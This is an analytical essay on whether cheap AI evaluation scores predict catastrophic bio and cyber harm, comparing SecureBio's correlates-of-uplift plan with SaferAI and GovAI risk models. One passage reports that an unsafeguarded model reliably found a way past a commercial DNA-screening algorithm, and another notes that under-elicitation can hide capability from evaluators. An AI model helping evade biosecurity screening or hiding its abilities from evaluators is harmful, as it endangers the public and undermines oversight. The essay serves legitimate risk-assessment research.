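# Do cheap evaluation scores predict the risk of severe harm?

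## What the tests measure and what they are used to predict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a hospital's network. AI companies and some governments run these tests, often before a model's release, and the companies use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Most of the tests are fairly cheap question sets, simulated tasks or hacking exercises. The harms are rare and very large, and some, most notably an AI-assisted epidemic, have no past cases to count. Anyone using the scores to predict these harms therefore has to rely on inference, and specialists disagree about how much can be inferred from the scores.

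SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, maintains the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a fixed set of questions in text and images about practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of the human experts at this kind of troubleshooting, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people could now start an epidemic who could not have done so before. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out from their tests that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

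For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five expert teams on the VCT. Most participants did not expect a model to match that team until after 2030, but within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that o3 already had.

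The median expert's answers imply that epidemic risk would be five times higher, a rise of 1.2 percentage points, if models scored high on a question set. That rise is not the effect of virology knowledge alone, because a forecast conditional on a high score also reflects whatever else the experts imagined about a world with models that good.

The VCT is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that evaluators score the same way for every model. The VCT score is a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for something else. The epidemic is the outcome, the thing people care about. The step from "matches the top team" to "1.5% a year" is a mapping, a rule that converts a proxy score into an estimate of the outcome. This mapping came from expert judgement, while others come from fitting a curve to data.

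### The chain from score to damage

Predicting deaths from a benchmark score depends on three separate predictions. The score has to predict what a person can do with access to the model, that ability has to predict a completed harmful act, and the act has to predict the damage. Any of these can fail even if the other two hold.

A benchmark gives the model a question that is already written out, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice a problem, describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense, and then carry it out by hand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models have far surpassed PhD-level performance on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support PhD researchers give. The quantity of interest here is uplift, which is how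 much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone. If 5% of beginners finish a procedure with the internet and 25% do so with the internet and a model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of five.

Evaluators must infer even the model's own ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, or because the tester gave it poor instructions and no tools.

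Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Companies can count exactly how often a human driver had to take over from a self-driving car, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that an accurate count of such events can still be a bad measure of safety until someone has shown how the count relates to safety. The same applies to a biology exam whose scores people treat as a measure of laboratory skill.

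A harmful act requires more than ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder of requirements (expertise, money, materials, access and personnel) leading to a gate, the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A model may supply one or two of these requirements. The harm would still be out of reach for a novice without a laboratory, but a trained expert with equipment may have lacked only what the model supplies. The same score can therefore correspond to very different risks, depending on who has the model.

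The difficulty of causing harm is separate from the severity of that harm. For a released pathogen, severity depends on whether the pathogen spreads and how lethal it is.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks this route into six factors for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. It multiplies the factors to get expected deaths per year and rates how much evidence exists for each. The factors fit the chain as follows.

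| Prediction | Factor | Evidence, as Righetti rates it |
|---|---|---|
| From score to what a person can do | Chance of making a known virus in a laboratory | Low |
| From ability to a harmful act | Number of people with the education and money | High |
| From ability to a harmful act | Chance of getting past screening and police | Medium |
| From ability to a harmful act | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
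| From act to damage | Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | Low |
| From act to damage | Deaths if it does | High (from natural pandemics) |

A virology question set is directly relevant to one of the six factors, the chance of laboratory success, which experts disagree about. A perfect test of laboratory skill would not change the estimates of the other five.

A large gain in measured skill need not produce an equally large rise in the risk of severe harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a laboratory trial in which 25% of novices with a model completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. Given this fivefold difference, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This may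 be partly because the survey also counted accidental releases as human-caused, and coaching novice terrorists would not affect the risk of those.

The problem extends beyond biology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists predicting real-world harm from evaluation results as an unsolved problem, because real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and most evaluations examine one model in isolation.

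### Ranking, averages and worst cases

Evaluators use scores for several purposes, and a score can be good enough for one and useless for another. The least demanding use is ranking models, which only requires the order to be right. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, describes how a developer can treat a new model as safe enough if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough. Any error in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one.

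To predict an average outcome, the score should yield a number, such as the share of novices who would complete a procedure with the model's help. The most direct way to get that number is what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation assessment, in which people attempt a large part of the harmful sequence in simulated form, with and without the model, and evaluators count the successes. A benchmark can replace the simulation only after someone has fitted a mapping from benchmark scores to simulation results, which requires trials with models of different strengths. A trial with one model gives a single point, which isn't enough to determine the slope of a line. Knowing how the models rank doesn't determine the slope either. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, novices using them might succeed 5%, 6% and 7% of the time, or 5%, 30% and 90% of the time, and the ranking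 would be the same in both cases.

Predicting how often the worst outcomes occur is even harder. Suppose seventy novices attempt a ten-step procedure, and each completes three steps without help. With model A, all seventy complete four steps. With model B, sixty still complete three, but ten complete all ten. The average is four steps in both groups, so a mapping that predicted the average perfectly would give both models the same result. But if the harm requires all ten steps, ten people can cause it with model B and none can with model A. Predictions from an imperfect proxy also tend to lie closer to the average than the true values do (an effect called shrinkage), which makes extreme cases even harder to detect.

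The usual check on a mapping is calibration. A mapping is well calibrated if, among cases given the same prediction, the average outcome is close to that prediction. If a rule predicts a 20% success rate for a dozen trials, the average success rate in those trials should be near 20%. Before a real trial with novices, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 27% of the group with AI models to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. One trial is too few to show whether forecasters are badly calibrated in general, but more trials could show this.

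This check is close to impossible for the epidemic estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's two figures are 0.3% and 1.5% a year. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% at the lower rate and about 86% at the higher one. A decade without an epidemic would therefore hardly help show which figure is right, although they differ by a factor of five and might justify quite different safeguards.

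Evidence that a benchmark ranks models well is the easiest kind to collect, but it does not justify using the benchmark for the other two purposes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* lists comparing systems, estimating risks and predicting future behaviour as separate objectives, and warns that the right interpretation of a result may depend on which one the evaluator had in mind.

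### Two meanings of "tail"

Discussions of severe harm often refer to "tail risk", after the thin ends of a probability curve, and the word covers two different things.

In one sense, the tail consists of rare events. If a model produced a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test with a thousand queries would miss the behaviour 99.9% of the time. Yet Bengio and colleagues say that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them sent a single query, the dangerous answer would turn up about 700 times a week.

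In the other sense, the tail consists of large losses, however often they occur. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. *ANCHOR* (2026) adopts this definition for its tests of AI agents. Thresholds vary considerably between sources. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts those that kill at least 100,000, so their annual probabilities are not directly comparable.

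"Tail risk" can mean that a failure is rare or that its harm is extreme, and a failure can have one property without the other. A chatbot that insults one user in a million fails rarely, and each failure does little harm. If a model reliably wrote working attacks on widely used software, testers would see the behavior often, and the losses could still be enormous. An engineered epidemic is both rare and extremely harmful, which may be why people confuse the two senses.

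Running more queries can in principle establish how often a model gives a dangerous answer. Estimating how many people die requires evidence from outside the model, however many queries are run, because deaths also depend on what happens in hospitals and airports and on how public health authorities respond.

### The cost of a better measurement

An uplift study measures something closer to the outcome than these proxies do, but it takes more money and time. It is an experiment that compares people with and without access to an AI model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of an uplift study with enough participants to detect an effect at millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it took to build, so the cost gap widens with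 each additional model tested.

Testing ten friends in a rented laboratory for a weekend would be cheaper, but SecureBio considers such an experiment hardly better than anecdote. It expects that safety researchers might repeat a proper study once a year, rather than for every model release. By the time the results are available, the companies may well have replaced the models the participants used.

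Uplift studies, the expensive option, are also proxies. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers usually substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising pharmaceuticals. An uplift study measures what people can do, which would otherwise be a guess, but the steps from there to an attack and to its death toll remain guesses however much the study costs.

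### Three views of what the scores are worth

SecureBio argues that cheap scores are noisy but usable estimates of real capability, and that a few good uplift studies could calibrate them well enough for monitoring every new model.

Another view, represented by Righetti's work, is that a score is informative about severe harm only when used in an explicit risk model. History and expert judgement supply the factors that no test of the AI model can measure.

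Sceptics hold that the scores provide little information about severe harm. They argue that the questions leave out the obstacles that stop real attackers. They also point out that models have rapidly approached the maximum score on most of the published multiple-choice sets, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* documents.

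## The view that cheap scores can serve as estimators of risk

In SecureBio's 2026 essay on the evidence hierarchy, Jasper Götting, a virologist who now directs the organisation's AI group, set out the case for calibrating cheap scores against a few uplift studies. He was answering critics who ask why anyone bothers with benchmarks that don't measure the obstacles real attackers face. SecureBio has a stake in the answer because it builds the VCT and other benchmarks and tests models for AI companies.

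The essay sorts evidence about AI and biological weapons into four tiers. The lowest is theoretical argument, which includes studying why past bioweapon attempts failed, interviewing experts and running forecasting exercises. The survey estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% belong to this tier, the only one that has so far produced a probability of an epidemic. SecureBio says theoretical arguments attracted the field's first researchers and funding, but doubts that they can convince a sceptic or support a costly decision.

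The second tier consists of evaluations, which range from multiple-choice biology exams to tasks in which an AI agent redesigns a pathogen's genome on a computer. SecureBio considers the genome tasks better evidence than the exams.

Uplift studies in real laboratories rank above evaluations. SecureBio considers only one so far to be large enough, a trial by the research group Active Site. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that such experiments are difficult to do well and take months to plan and run. If the designers misjudge how hard the tasks should be or how long the trial should last, they can miss a real effect, and readers may conclude that there is no risk.

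The top tier is actual attacks and near misses. Even an attack might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already almost capable and got a little help, which would be hard to prove. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years.

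SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug discovery, which cost less than clinical trials and provide better evidence than reasoning about how a drug should work. Drug companies use these studies to choose which compounds to test in patients, not to estimate cure rates. The comparison therefore supports using benchmarks to decide which models need closer study, a more limited use than estimating risk.

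### Correlates of uplift

Companies replace models faster than researchers can repeat uplift studies, so SecureBio proposes finding "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how much a model helps people. The name comes from vaccine research, where researchers estimate clinical outcomes from "correlates of protection", immune responses that are easy to measure.

The method would work roughly as follows:

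1. Run a large uplift study and record how participants use the model.
2. Identify where participants failed despite the model's advice, and where they succeeded because of it.
3. Match each of these points to benchmark questions that test the same ability, and write new questions where none exist.
4. Check whether models that helped participants more also score higher on those questions, and by a similar margin.
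5. Give the questions to each new model, ideally before its release, and estimate its uplift from the score.

If several novices in a trial ruined their cell cultures because model A didn't recognise contamination in their photographs, researchers would look for benchmark questions about spotting contamination. If model A failed those questions and model B passed them, the researchers would predict that more of model B's users would get past this stage. They could check the prediction by running a second trial with model B. SecureBio expects that, after enough successful checks, the benchmark would provide an estimate at about a tenth of the cost of a new trial.

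The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers could use results from realistic simulations to decide what score on a cheaper test should worry them. It also suggests that uplift studies might be more useful as periodic checks on the whole field than as tests of each model.

A commenter on SecureBio's essay pointed out that the matching relies on guessing both that the newer model would have given the struggling participant a better answer and that this answer would have changed the result. A novice who can't hold a pipette steady may fail with either model.

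Step 5 also assumes that the relationship between score and uplift is the same for the new model as for the models in the study. For that to be true, evaluators must at least keep the test the same. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan for a group of biology evaluators from several countries, lists the prompts, tools, safeguards and scoring method among the things that can change a score when the model has not changed. Even setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change the score, and evaluators don't always report the setting.

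The users and their circumstances have to stay similar too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, because the systems and the people using them vary so much. If novices learn to send the model photographs at every step, their success rate could rise while the benchmark score stays the same. Uplift also depends on the comparison group. As ordinary search engines and software add AI features, people in the "internet only" group get some AI help as well, so measured uplift can fall even if the model is as useful as before.

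Finally, scores predict uplift only while the same obstacle limits users. Once a model answers every question about contamination correctly, a lack of manual skill or materials may limit users instead, and a higher score would then predict no further uplift. Training can also weaken the relationship if a developer improves a model's performance on test questions without equally improving its ability to guide a beginner.

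The uplift studies that anchor the mapping also have errors. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe expects them to overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which Donoughe and Götting co-wrote with Zhang, Knight and others, begins by acknowledging that it is uncertain whether high biology scores translate into uplift for novices. The correlates proposal is a research plan, and no one has yet measured the relationship at its center.

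### Using low scores to rule out danger

SecureBio also uses benchmarks for rule-out, which means concluding from a low score that a danger is absent. If a model lacks the knowledge a novice would need, it can't pass that knowledge on. For this argument, developers need only a score below which the model's help would be useless to an attacker, not a full mapping from score to risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to set this threshold. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert on key technical tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains.

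The argument depends on testing the model at full strength. NTI adds that the test must be sensitive to the capability in question, since otherwise a low score may reflect a poor test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much safeguards can hide. In one task, OpenAI's model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version meant for release refused, whereas a version without safeguards or trained refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, reliably finding a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening algorithm. An evaluator who tested only the release version and counted refusals as failures would have missed this ability.

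Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten can give dangerous help and that 90% of harmless models score low. If only 5% of dangerous models score low under full-strength testing, a low-scoring model has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If half of them score low under weak testing, the chance is about 6%, not much lower than the 10% before testing. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

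Even a sound rule-out can later become invalid. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with better ones next year. Attackers could also combine two models, each supplying what the other lacks.

Quick biology tests have largely stopped being useful for ruling out risk in the strongest models. Anthropic reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that passing them isn't enough for a strong argument that the risk is high. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's question sets, so it is hard to argue that it lacks the knowledge. Low scores can still help rule out risk in weaker models, and in the best models on harder tests that they still fail.

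### Comparison with earlier models

Comparing a new model with one already on the market avoids the need to convert scores into risk, because a new model that is no more capable and has the same safeguards should add little risk, whatever the older model's risk is. Benchmarks suit this purpose because, as Epoch AI notes, no other type of evaluation makes it easy to compare results numerically over time and between companies. SecureBio tests the models listed on its public dashboard with identical settings and combines scores into a single "Bio Capabilities Index".

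However, the most worrying models usually score higher than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio puts this about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. The gain suggests that the newer model knows more rare biology, but it could correspond to no change in risk or to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum considers modest gains acceptable if a model is far from a dangerous level of capability, and warns that small gains may matter if it is close. A developer therefore has to judge how close the model is to that level, although comparing models was supposed to avoid such absolute judgements.

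The nine-point improvement is uncertain. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on World-Class Bio when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, but the later comparison implies a score of about 59%. That gap is about two-thirds as large as the reported improvement, and a different version of the model or different settings might explain it.

Refusals can change the ranking too. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. The April assessment concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It gave no probability of harm, and comparing scores could not have produced one.

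### Errors that SecureBio concedes

SecureBio accepts many of the critics' points about how scores go wrong. Scores usually understate capability because of under-elicitation, which means the test fails to bring out all a model can do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case outside biology. On tasks reproducing the results of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 scored 51% with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 95% with another.

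Scores can also be too high, for example when a model has memorised benchmark questions and answers that leaked into its training data. But companies have a reason to keep scores on dangerous tasks low when a high score would trigger restrictions. Because some of these errors raise scores and others lower them, and they can vary between models, evaluators can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

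Threshold effects are harder to handle because they would cause problems even if every score were accurate. SecureBio gives the example of programming, where benchmark scores tend to rise predictably but the use of AI agents rose sharply once they became good enough for real jobs. Something similar could happen in a laboratory. If a procedure has ten independent steps and a novice completes each with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 70% to 80% increases that chance from about 3% to 11%, and raising *p* to 90% increases it to 35%. A straight line fitted to the first improvement would badly underpredict the second. SecureBio thinks it may be impossible to predict where such jumps will occur in biology.

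Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. SecureBio's answer is to introduce a harder benchmark while the old one still works and run some models on both, so that the record of scores stays continuous. This links the new scores to the old ones but not to uplift, so evaluators would be applying a mapping based on trials of weaker models to stronger models that no trial has covered.

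Donoughe adds that experts can't write reliable answers to questions beyond their own ability. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, since running the experiments would then provide the answers.

A benchmark can remain useful after it saturates. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents with nearly identical scores still differed in cost and reliability. But they think benchmarks are not enough to judge how useful an agent is to people. They had to run a separate experiment with human participants to learn that working with an agent more than halved the time people needed.

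### The argument from scarcity

SecureBio responds to critics that dismissing evaluations wholesale means asking for evidence the field can't produce, because uplift studies are expensive and companies release models often. Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, which SecureBio says critics rarely consider.

The slowness and expense of uplift studies are a good reason to run benchmarks, since a company deciding on a release next week can't use a trial that ends next year. But uplift studies would be just as slow and expensive whether benchmark scores tracked uplift closely or not at all, so these drawbacks are no evidence of how accurate the scores are. In its own essay, SecureBio describes the link between evaluation performance and potential harm as poorly understood.

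The reply also works only against people who reject evaluations entirely. A critic can accept that companies should run benchmarks on every model and, like SecureBio, ask for just enough trials to check how scores map to risk. The comparison with drug discovery supports this critic. Drug developers have tested many compounds both in test tubes and in clinical trials, so they know how often promising test-tube results fail in patients, while evaluators of biological risk have one trial that SecureBio considers large enough.

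The scarcity argument is much stronger for using an unchecked proxy's high scores as a reason for caution than for using its low scores as a reason to relax. A company that adds safeguards because of a misleadingly high score pays for protection it didn't need and inconveniences some legitimate users, whereas removing safeguards because of a misleadingly low score could contribute to an epidemic.

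There is not yet enough evidence to settle how accurate the scores are. NTI's working group, which receives technical advice from SecureBio, states that no capability evaluation, safeguard test or uplift study directly measures biological risk. In its August 2026 plan, the group says that its research agenda, which it has not yet written, may include studies of how benchmark results relate to uplift findings.

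## The view that scores need a risk model and expert judgement

The trials that SecureBio's proposal depends on could take years. Even a precise estimate of uplift would not show how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and GovAI, a non-profit research group, try to address both problems with a risk model. They describe a specific scenario, divide it into steps and quantities, and give each one a number. A test score then changes only the numbers it is relevant to. Where no data link the score to a number, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists.

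### A pilot with one benchmark and one step

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach on one step of a cyberattack, installing malware. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The full scenario has six parts: the number of groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chances of success at phishing, at malware and at the final theft, and the damage. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of completing the malware step without an AI model at 25%.

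The proxy was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from security competitions. In each puzzle, players break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and Cybench records how long the fastest human team took. AI models rarely solve a puzzle that took humans a long time if they fail the quicker ones, so the hardest puzzle a model can solve roughly indicates its ability. The researchers picked five puzzles relevant to malware.

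| Puzzle | Fastest human team | What it requires | Experts' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Finding hidden text in a malicious script | 25.5–28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Exploiting a memory error in a network program | 27–45% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | Getting around a filter on Python commands | 30–45% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | Escaping a restricted Python environment | 33–60% |
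| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | Getting past a firewall that protects a website | 38–75% |

For each puzzle, the experts estimated the probability that the criminals would create malware using an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They had to assume that the criminals had already got past any safeguards. In the two-hour online workshop, the experts had 15 minutes per puzzle. They spent half of that time reading and making a first estimate, then five minutes discussing it in one of two groups, and the rest revising it.

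Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted and seven answered for every puzzle, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The answers in the table come from the remaining five.

The main result was that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. However, none of the five final answers for the hardest puzzle fell within that range. Three experts said 70%, 70% and 75%, and two said 38%, so the average of about 58% was not the view of anyone in the workshop.

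The three high answers came from one group and the two low ones from the other. Experts in the first group argued that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that solves difficult problems. The other group replied that the puzzles are isolated challenges whereas real malware work is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after seeing two colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. The five answers may therefore be little more informative than two independent opinions.

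Participants also said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Some doubted the order, since a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. Two of the five experts gave lower estimates for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable had taken the fastest human team three times as long.

Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and that the field needs uplift studies and other tests closer to the real task.

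Newer systems have replaced the models that the pilot used as reference points (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). One can still look up a newer model on the mapping's curve, because the experts judged hypothetical models by what they could solve. But as models improve, they move towards the end of the curve where the experts disagreed most.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They object that companies set thresholds for what a model can do and add safeguards when it crosses them, but don't estimate the risk itself. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much a safeguard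 reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

The method works as follows:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The researchers' categories allow hundreds of combinations, which they narrowed to nine, ranging from amateurs who phish for money to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers then split the success probability into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods.
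3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and other records that mostly predate criminals' widespread use of AI, and have a specialist check the numbers. To test this check, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. Out of 24 cyber benchmarks, the researchers kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
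5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark up to a given task. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get an expected annual loss, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts.

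The output is a range of expected losses for each level of benchmark performance, which a company or regulator could compare with a dollar limit.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI models from late 2025 increased the estimated loss, and models that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The late-2025 estimates are also out of date, because developers have since released much stronger models. Those estimates were based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI coding agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench.

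### Two benchmarks for every factor

The estimates of AI's effect in all nine scenarios rest on two benchmarks, and each factor uses only one of them. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), though several scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For now, they assume that a model good at hacking puzzles also has some of the other skills an attacker needs, and they ask the experts to judge how much.

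Murray and colleagues also reply that they split success into steps small enough for one benchmark to measure each adequately, and that they plan to develop statistical models that combine several benchmarks into one measure of capability. Splitting is a reasonable answer for a step such as exploiting a flaw in a website, which closely resembles a BountyBench task. It is a weaker answer for the number of attackers or the damage per attack, because no benchmark puzzle resembles either.

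Errors in the scores would affect every scenario at once. Under-elicitation, for example, would make the experts' answers too low for all nine types of attack, so adding up the scenarios wouldn't average the error away. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of under-elicitation would matter more than any other number in the calculation if they included it explicitly.

### Estimates beyond anything observed

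The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to complete one scenario, in which a criminal group uses ransomware against small companies. Nine agreed. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert faced up to 50 questions in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between.

At the top level, the experts had to imagine an AI model that solved all of BountyBench, when the best available agent solved an eighth of it. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, as the benchmark tasks became harder. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, which may only be because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

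Murray and colleagues calculated, for each expert, the correlation between distance from the group's average and the width of the range given. Experts far from the average might be expected to give wider ranges because their colleagues disagree, but the correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some of the outliers were about as confident as anyone else. Nobody knows the true values, so this doesn't show that the outliers were wrong.

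SaferAI argues that nuclear regulators also ask experts for estimates where data are scarce, and that publishing numbers lets specialists find exactly where they disagree. The pilot supports the second point, because it narrowed a vague dispute about AI and hacking to whether competition puzzles resemble malware work, which researchers could investigate. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, whereas SaferAI's experts were estimating the effects of AI models that didn't exist yet.

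Murray and colleagues want to check the estimates by publishing predictions before uplift studies begin and comparing them with the results. Security companies could check other estimates. In one scenario, the number of "double extortion" attacks per criminal group (where criminals lock a victim's data and also threaten to publish it) would rise sharply once AI models can solve all of BountyBench. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of AI capability, because the models and the attacks are both changing quickly.

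### Simulated experts

An expert working part-time can take up to a month to provide estimates for one scenario. For the remaining scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked all the resulting estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, these gaps compound. If the simulated figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each half the human ones, the expected loss would be an eighth of the human estimate. Murray and colleagues found that the human estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more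 than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that a more capable model would help attackers less. These predictions contradict the question's assumption that a model that solves a harder task can also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been responding to how relevant each task looked, or that the official ranking of the tasks may be wrong. They warn that the simulated totals may be systematically too low.

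In an earlier test, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. This offers limited reassurance when the human groups disagree, because using simulated experts then means favouring one group's judgement over the other's. Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Converting a laboratory result into expected deaths

For biology, GovAI published Righetti's six-factor model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. It starts from a hypothetical trial result, which is further along the chain than the benchmark score SaferAI starts from. Righetti supposes that an AI model enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

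The inputs come from past bioterrorism cases, interviews with specialists, a forecasting survey and reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate. No lone attacker has caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, so for steps without precedent Righetti looks for comparable events in other fields.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
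| Laboratory biologists with PhDs (about 150,000) who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates (about 20 million) who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people (about 200 million) who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Biologists who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Graduates who would try | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others who would try | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
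| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

With these inputs, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the level OpenAI's safety framework treats as severe harm. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work. Their median estimates were lower, with the annual probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's web summary of Righetti's report also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, but with about 10,000 expected deaths.

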